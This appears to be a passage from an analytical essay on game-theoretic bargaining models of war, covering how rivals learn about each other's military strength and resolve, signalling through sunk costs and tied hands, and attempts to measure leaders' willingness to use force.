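When B's cost of fighting is the unknown, the speed of bargaining matters because the sooner A can improve its offer, the less B loses by waiting. Even a reluctant B will then hold out for almost as much as a resolved one would get. A gains little by starting low, and it soon offers enough to satisfy the most resolved type. Economists call this logic the Coase conjecture when they apply it to a monopolist whose customers refuse to pay a high price because they expect it to fall.

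Powell noted that the result for costs assumes that types who find fighting more costly also find waiting more costly. If the cost of mobilising is unrelated to the cost of fighting, resolved and reluctant types lose the same amount by waiting, and A is no better placed than if the unknown were strength. This could easily happen, because mobilising mainly costs money while fighting also costs lives. A rich government that dreads casualties could keep its army at the border for months without revealing how willing it is to fight.

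Powell's results suggest the same conclusion as Fey and Ramsay's theorems on bargaining procedures, but they are specifically about how quickly one side can make offers.

### When fighting has nothing more to teach

In Powell's game, A can only become more pessimistic as the war goes on, because B shows strength both by refusing offers and by surviving battles. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, studied a game in which A can also become more optimistic. The two sides fight over a series of military objectives, one battle at a time, and a side is defeated when it has lost them all. They take turns making offers, and a battle follows each refusal. B knows A's chance of winning a battle, but A knows only that it is either low, medium or high.

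If both sides care enough about the future, A starts with an offer that only a weak B would accept. If B refuses, they fight a battle and B makes the next offer. A moderately strong B proposes terms that A accepts. A very strong B makes a demand that it knows A will reject, because it has to fight another battle to show that it is not the moderate type. After that battle, A offers enough to satisfy the very strong type, and the war ends. Even the strongest B therefore fights only two battles, unless one side suffers complete defeat first.

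Slantchev concludes from this that, in general, fighting stops being useful once it can reveal nothing new. The two sides only have to agree on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win, and they can do so while the war is still undecided. A government can therefore also have a reason to start a war it does not expect to win. If a stronger rival slightly overestimates the government's strength, a short war followed by a settlement may benefit the government.

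A learns more from B's behaviour in negotiations than from battles. A strong army can lose a battle, so no series of defeats can prove that B is weak, but B's refusal of an offer can rule out a type completely. Slantchev admits that this is partly because the game forces both sides to keep making offers. Battles still affect the terms. A asks for more after a victory, and a strong B may refuse to settle just after a defeat, which would help explain why armies so often try to gain ground just before a ceasefire.

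Strength is the only unknown in this game, but the strong type shows it largely by accepting the losses of another battle, and a resolved type could show its resolve in the same way. Someone who saw only the negotiations would have trouble telling whether A had learned about strength or resolve.

In Powell's and Slantchev's models, the combatants exchange offers throughout the war. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, objected that in virtually all wars the two sides fight for long periods without making serious offers. He attributes this to a ratchet effect. If a rebel group accepts a modest offer, it reveals that it is weak, and a government that cannot bind itself will then offer it less. Weak rebels therefore have a reason to refuse, and the government can no longer use offers to tell them from strong ones.

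Slantchev's own explanation is that governments put off talks until there is an armistice because talks reveal too much. On either account, rivals may go through much of a war without talks, which teach them the most. They can still learn about each other's strength from battles, but their only evidence of the other side's cost tolerance is that it has not given up.

### News that makes a settlement less likely

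Many scholars concluded from this kind of work that fighting brings peace closer by reducing uncertainty. But Fey showed that a government can know more than it did before and still make an offer that its rival is more likely to refuse.

In Fey's model, A's chance of winning a war could be anything between 0 and 1, and A considers every value equally likely. Before making its demand, A observes one skirmish, which it wins with the same probability as it would win the war. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1. Without a skirmish, A would demand 0.9, and the risk of war would be 80%. If A loses the skirmish, it demands only 0.7, but the risk of war rises to 84% because the loss is also evidence that B is probably strong, and the lower demand does not fully make up for this.

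Bad news raises the risk in this way whenever the combined cost of war is below a quarter of the prize. When the combined cost is above three quarters, good news can also raise it by making A demand too much. The risk of war goes to zero only as the number of skirmishes A sees grows without limit. With five skirmishes and a combined cost below about 0.12, there is still at least a one-in-six chance that A will see results that make war more likely than if it had seen nothing.

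Fey found that a weak B does not settle early to avoid the skirmish, at least when the costs are equal and small. A understands that only the weakest types of B would want to settle, so it demands more than even they will accept.

William Reed had found the opposite in his ultimatum game, where a government with less uncertainty ran a smaller risk of war. But Reed narrowed the range of A's estimate without moving its average, while real news usually changes both.

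Fey shows that news from the battlefield can make war more likely, but not that it usually does. In the example, A is equally likely to win or lose the skirmish. The risk of war rises to 84% if A loses and falls to 67% if it wins, so the average is about 76%, which is lower than the 80% risk with no skirmish. The average falls after a single skirmish whenever the combined cost is less than half the prize. The results also concern only news about strength.

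### Laboratory games

In *Computational Models of Human Behavior in Wartime Negotiations*, Pynadath, Wang and Marsella had 240 people recruited online play Powell's and Slantchev's games against a computer program. Each person played each game twice, starting once with 72% of a territory and once with 28%. The program had the battlefield odds, but the human player did not. In Powell's game, each side had a 10% risk of collapse in every battle. In Slantchev's, the player had a 30% chance of winning each battle and started a little closer to defeat than to victory.

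The players screened their opponents, raising their offers from one round to the next more often than they lowered or repeated them. In Slantchev's game, they also adjusted their offers to battle outcomes, offering an average of 31.7% of the territory after winning a battle and 35.9% after losing one.

Settlements took an average of 3.13 rounds in Powell's game and 1.95 in Slantchev's. Pynadath and colleagues had predicted the reverse, reasoning that players would exhaust the information in Powell's game sooner because it contains less. But it seems at least as natural to expect people who learn faster to settle faster, so this result is at most weak evidence against Slantchev's principle.

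Players tended to make lower offers after the program attacked them and higher ones after it merely refused, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If an attack is a sign of strength, a player who is screening should respond with a better offer. Perhaps the players wanted to punish the program or avoid seeming to reward an attack.

Strength was the unknown in all four versions of the experiment, so the results cannot show whether people learn about costs differently than about strength. Other laboratory games do not settle this either, because they compared private information with the commitment problem, a different cause of war, and did not compare two kinds of private information. In those games, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

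### Evidence from real wars

Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field* (2008) came closest to separating the two unknowns. Ramsay reasoned that if governments learn their chances of winning from battles, a war should become more likely to end as they see more fighting. If war instead reveals resolve, governments that were bluffing should drop out early, leaving only the determined ones, so the chance that a war ends should rise at first and fall later.

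To test this, Ramsay used US Army data on 379 battles in 15 twentieth-century wars, divided into 35 pairs of opponents. Ramsay measured information by the number of days a pair had been in battle, and estimated the shape of its relationship to the end of fighting from the data instead of assuming a straight line. The chance that the fighting would end rose for the first 30 or 40 battle days and then fell over most of the remaining range. It rose again among the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Ramsay concluded that the evidence favoured screening over gradual learning about strength.

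The estimated chance of the war ending rose from about 8% after an ordinary battle to 25% after the most surprising victories and defeats, but the difference was not statistically significant. A weak effect would make sense if the result of a single battle depends a good deal on luck.

The main pattern held when Ramsay left out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars. It was less certain when Ramsay controlled for both the decade and the particular war, with a p-value of 0.114. The data leave out naval battles and mostly cover Western powers and Israel. Ramsay counted the last battle between two opponents as the end of their war, so the fighting between Britain and Japan in Malaya in 1941 counts as a one-battle war. Recoding doubtful cases like this did not change the results.

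A bigger problem is that screening also applies to strength. In Powell's game, weak types of B accept early offers for much the same reason as reluctant ones. Ramsay cites Slantchev's 2003 article as an example of screening, but strength is the only unknown in that article's game. A rise and then a fall could therefore come from wars in which the unknown was strength. It could even come from a mix of disputes that were easy and hard to settle, since the easy ones would end first even if nobody learned anything. Ramsay's result is better evidence against slow learning from battles than it is evidence that governments learned about resolve.

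Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) covers a much wider set of wars and finds more support for learning. It estimates when battle deaths occurred in every interstate war in the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue of wars since 1816. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and a country was more likely to make concessions when its battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely. These findings fit poorly with the long decline Ramsay found, although the two studies measure fighting differently and cover different wars.

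Weisiger also found that new leaders were more likely to end a war if they had no political ties to the leader who started it. Such leaders were more likely to come to power when the war was going badly, especially in autocracies. Weisiger treats this as one way a country acts on new information. But a new leader may simply be less willing to bear losses than the old one. In that case the war ends because the country's resolve has changed, not because anyone has learned what it was.

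Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) tested several predictions on 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991. The results supported the predictions that greater uncertainty makes wars longer and that information from the war itself matters more than information available beforehand. Weisiger argues in *Logics of War* that leaders who expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties, and that the most destructive wars have other causes. Ramsay also thinks that long wars need a different explanation from short ones.

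None of these studies cleanly separates uncertainty about strength from uncertainty about cost tolerance. That would be hard to do with records of battles and deaths, because the same events are evidence about both. If an army loses twenty thousand soldiers in a month and its government fights on, the enemy may conclude both that the army is weaker than expected and that the government is more willing to accept losses.

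A laboratory experiment could provide a better test. Experimenters could run two games in which the least that B will accept is the same, but A does not know B's strength in one and B's cost of fighting in the other. A could make several offers before each battle. Powell's results predict fewer battles when the cost is unknown, provided that waiting also costs more for the types with higher costs of fighting.

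## Why strength can be shown but willingness must be signalled

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 1,200 Union soldiers held Munfordville, Kentucky. They had already driven off one attack when a Confederate army of about 24,000 arrived and demanded their surrender. John Wilder, the Union commander, had heard several such demands by then and did not believe this one. He told the Confederates that if they were as strong as they said, they had no reason not to let him look. A Confederate general, Simon Buckner, agreed and took Wilder along the lines to count the guns. Wilder then surrendered without another battle.

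Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, gives this as one of many cases in which soldiers have proved their strength with little sacrifice. But if Wilder had doubted whether the Confederates would accept the casualties of an assault, he could not have found out by counting their guns. Soviet negotiators had this problem in 1939, when they wanted to know how much territory Finland would give up to avoid a war. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes how they spent months trying to find out, at one point asking repeatedly over a map whether the Finns might give up a certain island. The Finns realized what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

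Revealing strength also tends to be riskier than revealing resolve. Showing an army to an enemy may help the enemy defeat it, but a government that could prove how many deaths it would accept would usually give away nothing the enemy could use in battle.

### If proof were free

Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.55, 0.40 or 0.25, and A considers the three equally likely. War would cost each side 0.1. If A knows B's strength, they split equally what they save by not fighting, so B's share of the prize equals its chance of winning. If B doesn't show its strength, A offers B the average share for the types A thinks would stay silent.

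If all three types of B stay silent, A offers 0.40. The strongest type would rather fight than accept this, since war is worth 0.45 to it, but it can get 0.55 by letting A's inspectors in. A then knows that a silent B is not the strongest type and offers it only 0.325. The middle type now does better by letting inspectors in too, which gets it 0.40. Only the weakest type has nothing to gain from an inspection, so A takes silence as proof of weakness and offers 0.25. A learns B's strength in every case, and there is no war.

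Economists call this process unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace it to work from the 1980s, which found that being able to prove something is often enough to lead someone to reveal it. But unravelling can stop if A is not sure that B can prove anything, because a silent B might then be strong but unable to show it. It can also stop if B has to give something up to provide proof.

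DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which the inspection itself harms the side being inspected. B's army has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who come to judge the army's strength will also find the weak point, and A can then attack it whatever the two sides have agreed. Suppose this attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.12. In the example above, the strongest type would then get 0.43 if it showed its army and 0.45 if it fought, so it stays silent and goes to war, even though it could have proved its strength.

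### Why a weak army may also keep its secrets

Fearon conceded that nobody had worked out why states conceal their strength. Lindsey offers one explanation, which is that revealing a plan helps the enemy counter it.

Suppose B can attack in the north, where both sides know what to expect, or in the south, where only B knows how good its plans are. A can guard only one, and B's chance of winning doubles if A guards the wrong one. A weak B would attack in the north and win with probability 0.2 if A guards it and 0.4 if A does not. A strong B would attack in the south, where its chances are 0.4 and 0.8.

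If B reveals its plans, A guards the right place, so a settlement gives a weak B 0.2 and a strong B 0.4. If B keeps its plans secret and A is equally likely to guard either place, B's chance of winning is 0.3 on average if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. With a cost of war of 0.08, fighting is worth 0.22 to a weak B and 0.52 to a strong one, so both do better by fighting than by revealing their plans.

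A could prevent the war by offering enough to satisfy a weak B. If only strong types refused that offer, refusing would reveal B's plans, so a strong B would do better to settle too. But A will not offer this much if it thinks B is probably weak.

In Lindsey's model, unlike the ordinary ultimatum game, weak types fight too, so a government that finds its rival willing to fight cannot conclude that the rival is strong. That may be one reason Fearon found no clear case of a leader drawing this conclusion. In the model, a war can also start because A overestimates B. When the Allies invaded Sicily in 1943, they had no realistic plan to attack Greece, but they persuaded the Germans that they might, which drew German forces away from Sicily.

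How much an army loses by showing itself therefore depends on what the enemy could do with the information. Wilder faced an army about twenty times the size of his own, and probably nothing he saw could have improved his defence. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three-quarters of the surprises concerned the direction or place of the attack. So governments may be fairly willing to let a rival count their tanks while keeping their plans for using them secret.

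A government's tolerance for losses, unlike its military plans, usually keeps its value when the enemy learns of it. If A learned that B would accept a hundred thousand deaths, A could not move its troops to make B accept fewer. If B could prove its resolve, unravelling should therefore work better than it does for strength, with the most resolved governments coming forward first. But A cannot inspect B's resolve, so B has to signal it by doing something that a less resolved government would not.

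### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can signal willingness. It can sink costs by spending money that it will not get back whatever happens. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down, such as voters' anger at a leader who breaks a public promise.

Suppose a reluctant B values a disputed province at 100 and a resolved B values it at 200. A would give up a tenth of the province if it believed B was resolved. This concession is worth 10 to a reluctant B and 20 to a resolved one. If B spends 15 on military exercises far from the border, A can infer that B is resolved, because a reluctant B would lose by doing the same even if it fooled A.

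This works because the two types put different values on the province. If both valued it at 100 and differed only in how well they could bear casualties, the concession would be worth 10 to each, and neither would spend 15 to get it. Sunk costs are therefore good evidence of how much a government values the stake, but they are evidence of its cost tolerance only if some risk of war remains after the signal, since the more tolerant type fears that risk less.

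Tying hands depends on the risk of war, so it can reveal either component of resolve. Suppose backing down would leave B with 30, while war is worth 25 to a reluctant B and 35 to a resolved one. B now promises in public to fight, and breaking the promise would cost it 10, so backing down is worth only 20. A resolved B loses nothing by this, because it would have fought anyway. A reluctant B would now have to choose between 20 and 25, so it would fight a war that it had wanted to avoid. It will make the promise only if it thinks A is likely to give way. (Tying hands can therefore create resolve as well as reveal it.)

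Sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when a government incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two differences allow four combinations. A government can also commit itself to future costs that it will bear whatever it does, as the United States does when it keeps nuclear weapons at a base abroad. Or it can incur a cost now and recover some of it by carrying out its threat. Most real signals are mixtures. The base, for example, also involves a sunk cost, because the money to build it has already been spent.

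Quek tested all four kinds of cost in controlled experiments. Costs that a government could recover by carrying out its threat made the threat more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds did so only when they were high. The results suggest that small signals of resolve often fail to make a threat more credible, although intelligence services may judge signals differently from the people in an experiment.

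### What a private threat can reveal

Fearon's earlier result, that a claim provides no evidence if making it carries no penalty, came from a model in which A could respond only by demanding more or less. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a government that receives a threat can also arm, find new allies or strike first, and that the danger of provoking such a response can make a private threat informative.

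Trager's main example is from 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had spent nothing and made no public promise, but Russia took the answer seriously. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, Bismarck's warning led Russia to drop the idea of declaring war on Austria. Germany had given the warning even though both sides knew that a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France.

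This can separate resolved types from reluctant ones. Suppose that a threat has an even chance of making A give way and an even chance of turning A towards B's enemies, in which case B would lose 10. A resolved B values the concession at 20, so it gains 5 on average by making the threat. A reluctant B values it at 5, so it would lose 2.5 on average and says nothing. B loses nothing by the act of threatening, but a reluctant B has a reason not to lie because, if A believed the threat, B would lose more than it gained on average.

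Showing resolve does not usually weaken a state's position, but Trager's model also contains an exception. Suppose B is very determined, thinks A is too, and thinks A does not realise how determined B is. A threat would probably lead A to prepare for war, so B may prefer to stay silent and catch A unprepared. Sometimes A would have given way if B had revealed its resolve, so B's silence leads to a war that could have been avoided.

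In this model, a government can only threaten or not threaten. Russia learned that Germany valued Austria's survival enough to risk driving Russia towards France, but not how long Germany would fight for it. Private diplomacy can probably distinguish more resolved governments from less resolved ones, without coming close to measuring the losses they would accept.

### When the signal also changes the balance

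The most familiar way to show resolve is to mobilise an army, which also makes the army more likely to win. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that scholars had neglected this double effect. Mobilising is a sunk cost, because the government must pay for it whatever happens. It also ties the government's hands, because a better chance of winning makes backing down less attractive.

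In one version of Slantchev's formula, B's chance of winning is its share of what the two sides have spent on mobilising. Suppose A has spent 2, and a reluctant B values the province at 30 and expects to lose 20 by fighting. If B also spends 2, it has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $15 - 20 = -5$, so B will back down if A resists. If B spends 6, it will win with probability 0.75. War is then worth $22.5 - 20 = 2.5$, and B will fight. (B has already paid for the mobilisation, so that money no longer affects the choice.)

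An observer who saw B spend 6 could be fairly confident that it was now ready to fight, but not that it had cared much about the province to begin with. Governments sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, although they do not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. Banks found that governments with a higher value for war run a greater risk of it, but here that finding no longer shows how much they value the stake, because their value for war depends on how well they have prepared. Two governments may even each mobilise enough to prefer war to giving way, but not enough to make the other give way.

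### Why a strong and resolved state may look neither

In the autumn of 1950, American leaders deciding whether to send forces into North Korea looked for signs that China would intervene and found few. China had issued warnings, but it had not visibly mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. In late November the American command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had in fact moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea, marching them over mountain roads with orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. These troops defeated the American-led offensive that began on 24 November.

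*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why China might hide its army even if it wanted to deter the Americans, which seems self-defeating. What a strong state wants its rival to believe during bargaining conflicts with what it wants the rival to believe in a war. In the model, B makes a demand of A. If A rejects it, A decides whether to mobilise more forces before they fight.

Suppose more forces would cost A 0.1. They would reduce B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 if B is strong, but only from 0.3 to 0.25 if B is weak. They are worth the money against a strong B and not against a weak one, so A mobilises if it thinks the chance of a strong B is above

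$$\frac{0.1 - 0.05}{0.2 - 0.05} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A large demand would reveal that B is strong, and if A still rejected it, B's chance of winning would fall by 0.2. A strong B may therefore make the same modest demand as a weak B, accepting a worse settlement if A agrees in order to keep its advantage if A refuses.

Lindsey objects that this depends on B being unable to prove its strength without much harm to itself. If a strong B could show its army when it made its demand, it would, and there would be no war. Lindsey is right about the model, but in Korea showing the army would have put it at risk, because American aircraft could have attacked the Chinese columns on the road. A stronger objection to Slantchev's explanation is some historians' claim that Chinese leaders wanted to fight in any case, though Slantchev disputes this.

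American leaders' mistake was largely to misjudge China's resolve. They took the lack of visible preparations as a sign that China did not mean to fight. China had no military reason to hide its willingness to fight, but revealing its army would have been the most convincing way to show it. A government that signals resolve by military means may therefore have to hide its resolve to keep its strength secret.

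### Uncertainty that governments create

So far, B has started with information that A lacks. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study states that start with no private information. Each chooses how much to spend on its military before they bargain, and each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about the amount, even though this creates a risk of war.

For example, suppose B secretly decides whether to buy extra weapons for 0.05. War is worth 0.4 to B with the weapons and 0.2 without them, before subtracting their cost. If A were sure that B would buy them, it would offer 0.4, and B would do better to save its money and accept the offer. If A were sure that B would not buy them, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to buy them and fight. So A cannot remain sure of what B will do.

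Suppose also that a war would leave A with 0.4 if B has the weapons. Then the only stable result is that B buys them half the time and A makes the low offer a quarter of the time. War breaks out when B has the weapons and A makes the low offer, which happens one time in eight. Both governments understand the whole situation, and the uncertainty comes entirely from B's choice of whether to buy the weapons.

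Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. Lindsey notes that the risk of war in their model disappears if states can reveal their arms perfectly. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro reports a related result, obtained with Alexandre Debs, about weapons programmes that would quickly shift the balance of power. If a rival can see the decision to start such a programme, the threat of attack deters the state from starting it, so peace prevails.

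In the example, A would need to look in the warehouse to learn whether B has the weapons. Studying B's history would not help much, because the best possible forecast is a 50 percent chance that B has them.

### Could willingness become verifiable?

DiGiovanni and Clifton study what would happen if the two sides could prove facts about themselves and control who learned them. In their model, each player hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other player's device. In their example of the hidden weak point, B's program would open the army to inspection only if A's program would accept the agreed settlement and not exploit the weak point. If A submitted any other program, B's would reveal nothing and punish A.

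They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the other was punishing it, including outcomes that waste nothing. These devices would remove the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay found, because a weak B could no longer pass as strong. In the earlier example where war cost each side 0.05, A and the strongest B together needed 1.05. If B could prove that A's chance of winning was only 0.45, A would need 0.40 instead of 0.55, leaving 0.10 to spare.

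The theorem assumes that each side can prove its private information, that neither can fake a proof, and that each can bind itself to carry out what its device decides. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that systems of the time lacked these abilities, and they offered the result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve. Their example is also about strength. A computer program that made its own decisions might prove its willingness to fight by showing its code, but the nearest thing a government has is a document such as an alliance treaty. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, which proved that Germany had promised to fight but not that it would keep the promise.

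Another suggestion is that AI might make lie detection much more reliable, so leaders could show they intended to keep the treaties they signed. The same tool could make a threat believable. In July 1914, a lie detector that both governments trusted would have removed the Germans' reason for ignoring the Russian foreign minister's warning.

This would work only if the test were accurate even for experienced politicians who had practised against it, the rival believed that nobody had tampered with it, and leaders agreed to take it. Unravelling might push leaders to agree, since one who refused would look irresolute. But the test could also include questions about war plans, and a leader might refuse only to protect those plans. The two sides would need to limit the questions in advance, much as B's program limits what A can do with an inspection.

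Even a perfect test would show only what the leader believed. The Russian foreign minister could have been sincere and still wrong about what the Tsar would decide. A leader who sincerely promises to fight on may lose office during the war, and Weisiger found that new leaders without ties to the one who started a war were more likely to end it. Leaders may also misjudge themselves. A leader who says the country will accept a hundred thousand deaths is predicting how leader, army and public will react to losses that none of them has yet experienced.

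## What resolve consists of and how well outsiders have judged it

How much loss a country will accept depends on more than its leader, who decides whether to go on fighting but needs an army that will obey and a public that will put up with the deaths and economic damage. To judge resolve, an outsider therefore has to assess what the country has at stake, its tolerance for losses, its leader, and the cohesion of its army and public.

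### The person and the situation

In a talk at UCSB, Joshua Kertzer asked why the United States halted its operations in Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu, while France fought on after losing more than 150,000 at Verdun. France had more at stake, and Kertzer agrees that the situation matters, because it determines what a country would lose by fighting and what it would lose by backing down, including its reputation. But people in the same situation weigh those losses differently. According to NSI's summary of a later talk, the traits that matter are patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. Psychologists use much the same traits to explain willpower in ordinary life.

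Kertzer tested this with laboratory and survey experiments and a study of great-power military interventions from 1946 to 2003, measuring the situation and the traits separately. Kertzer's slides for NSI report that resolve came from a combination of the two, that the traits were especially important, and that resolve helped explain outcomes even when measured independently of those outcomes. Measuring it independently matters because much writing on the subject is circular. It calls a country resolved because the country kept fighting, then uses that resolve to explain why the country kept fighting.

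Kertzer argues in *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) that differences in patience and attitude to risk also affect which costs of war people mind most. In an experiment with 317 participants, news of casualties raised the rate at which people gave up on an intervention by about 32% (plausible range 7% to 63%). Raising the reputational cost of backing down may have made them persist longer, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

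If Kertzer is right, an outsider who studies only the stakes will miss a large part of resolve. That part is also harder to observe, because outsiders cannot use a questionnaire to measure a foreign leader's self-control.

Kertzer and colleagues also studied how people judge the resolve of others. They asked members of the public which country in a dispute was more likely to stand firm, varying the countries' military capabilities, stakes, type of government, leader, past behaviour and current signals. They then ran experiments with 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, 64% of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. The politicians judged resolve in very similar ways to the public. Because the countries were hypothetical, there was no right answer against which to check either group's accuracy. People tend to treat military strength as a sign of resolve,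 which is a little worrying.

### What an outsider can observe

The stake is probably the easiest component to study, because outsiders can look at a government's declared aims, its history and the compromises it has refused. These usually change slowly, but not always. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, argues that South Vietnam became less valuable to the United States soon after the American escalation of 1965. Communists suffered a disaster in Indonesia late that year, and China then turned inward during the Cultural Revolution, so a Communist victory in Vietnam seemed less likely to spread. Anyone could observe both events, but it was harder to see that they would make Americans less willing to bear the costs of the war.

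Tolerance for casualties is harder to measure, even in a democracy that publishes its own losses. Lorell and Kelley (1985), in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell strongly as casualties rose. But the early research relied on sparse polling. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) note that Mueller's well-known study used 25 polls for Korea, which covered only 20 months of a 39-month period, and 24 polls for 73 months of the Vietnam War. A foreign analyst studying a dictatorship would normally have much less data.

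Public opinion can also reverse between two similar wars. RAND, an American research institute, compares Russian opinion on Chechnya in 1995 and 1999 in its work on national will to fight. Most Russians opposed the first Chechen war, but most supported the second when it began, shortly after bombs in apartment blocks killed about 300 people. An estimate of Russian tolerance from 1995 would have been badly out of date by 1999, although the enemy and the territory were the same.

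Economic tolerance raises the same problem. Outsiders can often estimate how much a blockade or sanctions will cost a country, but they have to guess how the population will react to shortages it has not yet experienced. RAND includes economic resilience and economic pressure among its influences on will to fight, alongside national identity, allies, relations between the government and the army, and how long the war has lasted. It also includes military capabilities, which makes sense for predicting whether a state will keep fighting, since an army that expects to win has more reason to go on. But a high will to fight in RAND's sense may therefore partly reflect material power, so it is a broader idea than resolve.

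An army's cohesion is mostly hidden until the fighting starts, when an enemy can count deserters and question prisoners. Konrad Kellen did this for RAND once the United States was at war in Vietnam. He found few defectors on the Communist side and no cases of whole units surrendering, which was good evidence of cohesion.

Cohesion can also disappear very quickly. In early 1975 the South Vietnamese army was running short of ammunition and spare parts when its government ordered a large retreat to more defensible lines. The retreat became a rout, and Saigon fell in April. Mueller thinks the collapse surprised even the North Vietnamese, who had probably expected to suffer far greater losses before winning. They had fought this army for well over a decade and knew it intimately.

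### Scoring leaders

Leaders are the component that researchers have worked hardest to measure. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, scored 2,965 national leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. They adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners infer a student's ability from a set of right and wrong answers. Here the "answers" are facts about a leader's life, such as whether the leader had served in the army, seen combat, joined a rebellion or come to power irregularly. The probability that leader $i$ has trait $j$ is

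$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j(\theta_i - \alpha_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the leader's willingness to use force. A leader whose willingness equals $\alpha_j$ has an even chance of having the trait, and $\beta_j$ is how sharply the trait separates hawks from doves. To tell the model which end of the scale is which, Carter and Smith coded Hitler as +1 and the Dalai Lama as −1.

The score has four versions. The simplest uses 11 traits, nearly all related to war and rebellion. The second adds information on political orientation and psychology, although the psychological index covers only 42 leaders. The other two use 36 traits, including a leader's education, former occupation and number of children.

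The scores do predict who starts international crises. On the second version, which predicted them best, a leader one standard deviation above average has about 50% higher odds of starting a crisis in a given year. The estimated chance is about 4% a year for an average leader and 13% for the highest-scoring one.

The score is not much help in forecasting a particular leader's behaviour. Adding it to a model closes less than 3% of the gap in fit between that model and a perfect one, though crises are rare, so nobody should expect a biography to do very well. Knowing only whether the leader had ever served in the military provides about half of that improvement.

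The versions with 36 traits also have a circularity problem. It isn't obvious whether having been an orphan or a police officer should make a leader more hawkish, so Carter and Smith chose the direction of 14 such traits by checking how each correlated with starting disputes. They then used starting disputes as one of the outcomes to test the scores. The two shorter versions avoid this problem.

A more basic limitation is that Carter and Smith measured willingness to use force, and tested that measure on who starts conflicts. Resolve in a long war is more a matter of willingness to keep accepting losses, and a leader who is quick to start a war could easily be quick to abandon it. Most of the traits are also fixed before a leader takes office, so the score would be nearly the same after three years of war as at the start.

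A leader's hold on office changes much faster. Carter, in *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, found that hawkishness and the wish to stay in power could together explain when leaders start crises, though neither could alone. Carter's results on which leaders lose office are also hard to reconcile with the common assumption that the public punishes leaders for starting conflicts. Outsiders know when the next election is due but rarely know about a coup in advance, and either could bring in a leader who is readier to end the war.

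#### What the leader does not know

Leaders may also be wrong about their own countries. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), an early draft paper, shows how this could cause a war even if each government knew everything about the other. Suppose A's army is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.75 chance of beating B, or middling, with a 0.5 chance. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the prize by fighting, and B knows how good A's army is. If A's leader also knew, A would demand 0.80 of the prize with a strong army and 0.55 with a middling one, and B would accept either demand.

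But A's leader has to rely on an intelligence agency that values victory 1.3 times as much as the leader does. With a middling army, war is worth $1.3 \times 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.60$ to the agency, compared with 0.55 from a settlement, so it reports that the army is strong. The leader expects the agency to report this whether or not it is true, and so learns nothing. A demand of 0.80 is worth 0.625 on average, more than the safe 0.55, so A makes it and goes to war half the time.

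Davis's model is about strength, and Davis admits it is implausible that B knows A's army better than A's own leader does. But generals could exaggerate their troops' morale for the same reason.

### Power against the willingness to suffer

The political scientist Steven Rosen compared the importance of strength and cost tolerance in a 1972 study of 40 international wars. Mueller quotes his finding that a side that is stronger but less tolerant of costs has 60/40 odds of winning. Rosen's example of such a side was the United States in Vietnam, so by this estimate the Americans were slight favourites.

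The estimate is rough. Even if one side had been stronger and the other more tolerant in all 40 wars, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the range would include even odds. A country's tolerance is also hard to measure. A country that wins stops losing people before it reaches its limit, so its losses show only the minimum it would tolerate. A country that surrenders may have reached its limit, or it may have lost the means to continue.

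### North Vietnam

American strategy in Vietnam depended on an estimate of North Vietnam's cost tolerance. Officials knew they could not easily destroy the North without invading it, and they didn't intend to invade. They hoped to inflict so much punishment that the North would stop trying to take over the South. The North might let the war fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece and Malaya, or accept a negotiated settlement, or give in to Soviet pressure.

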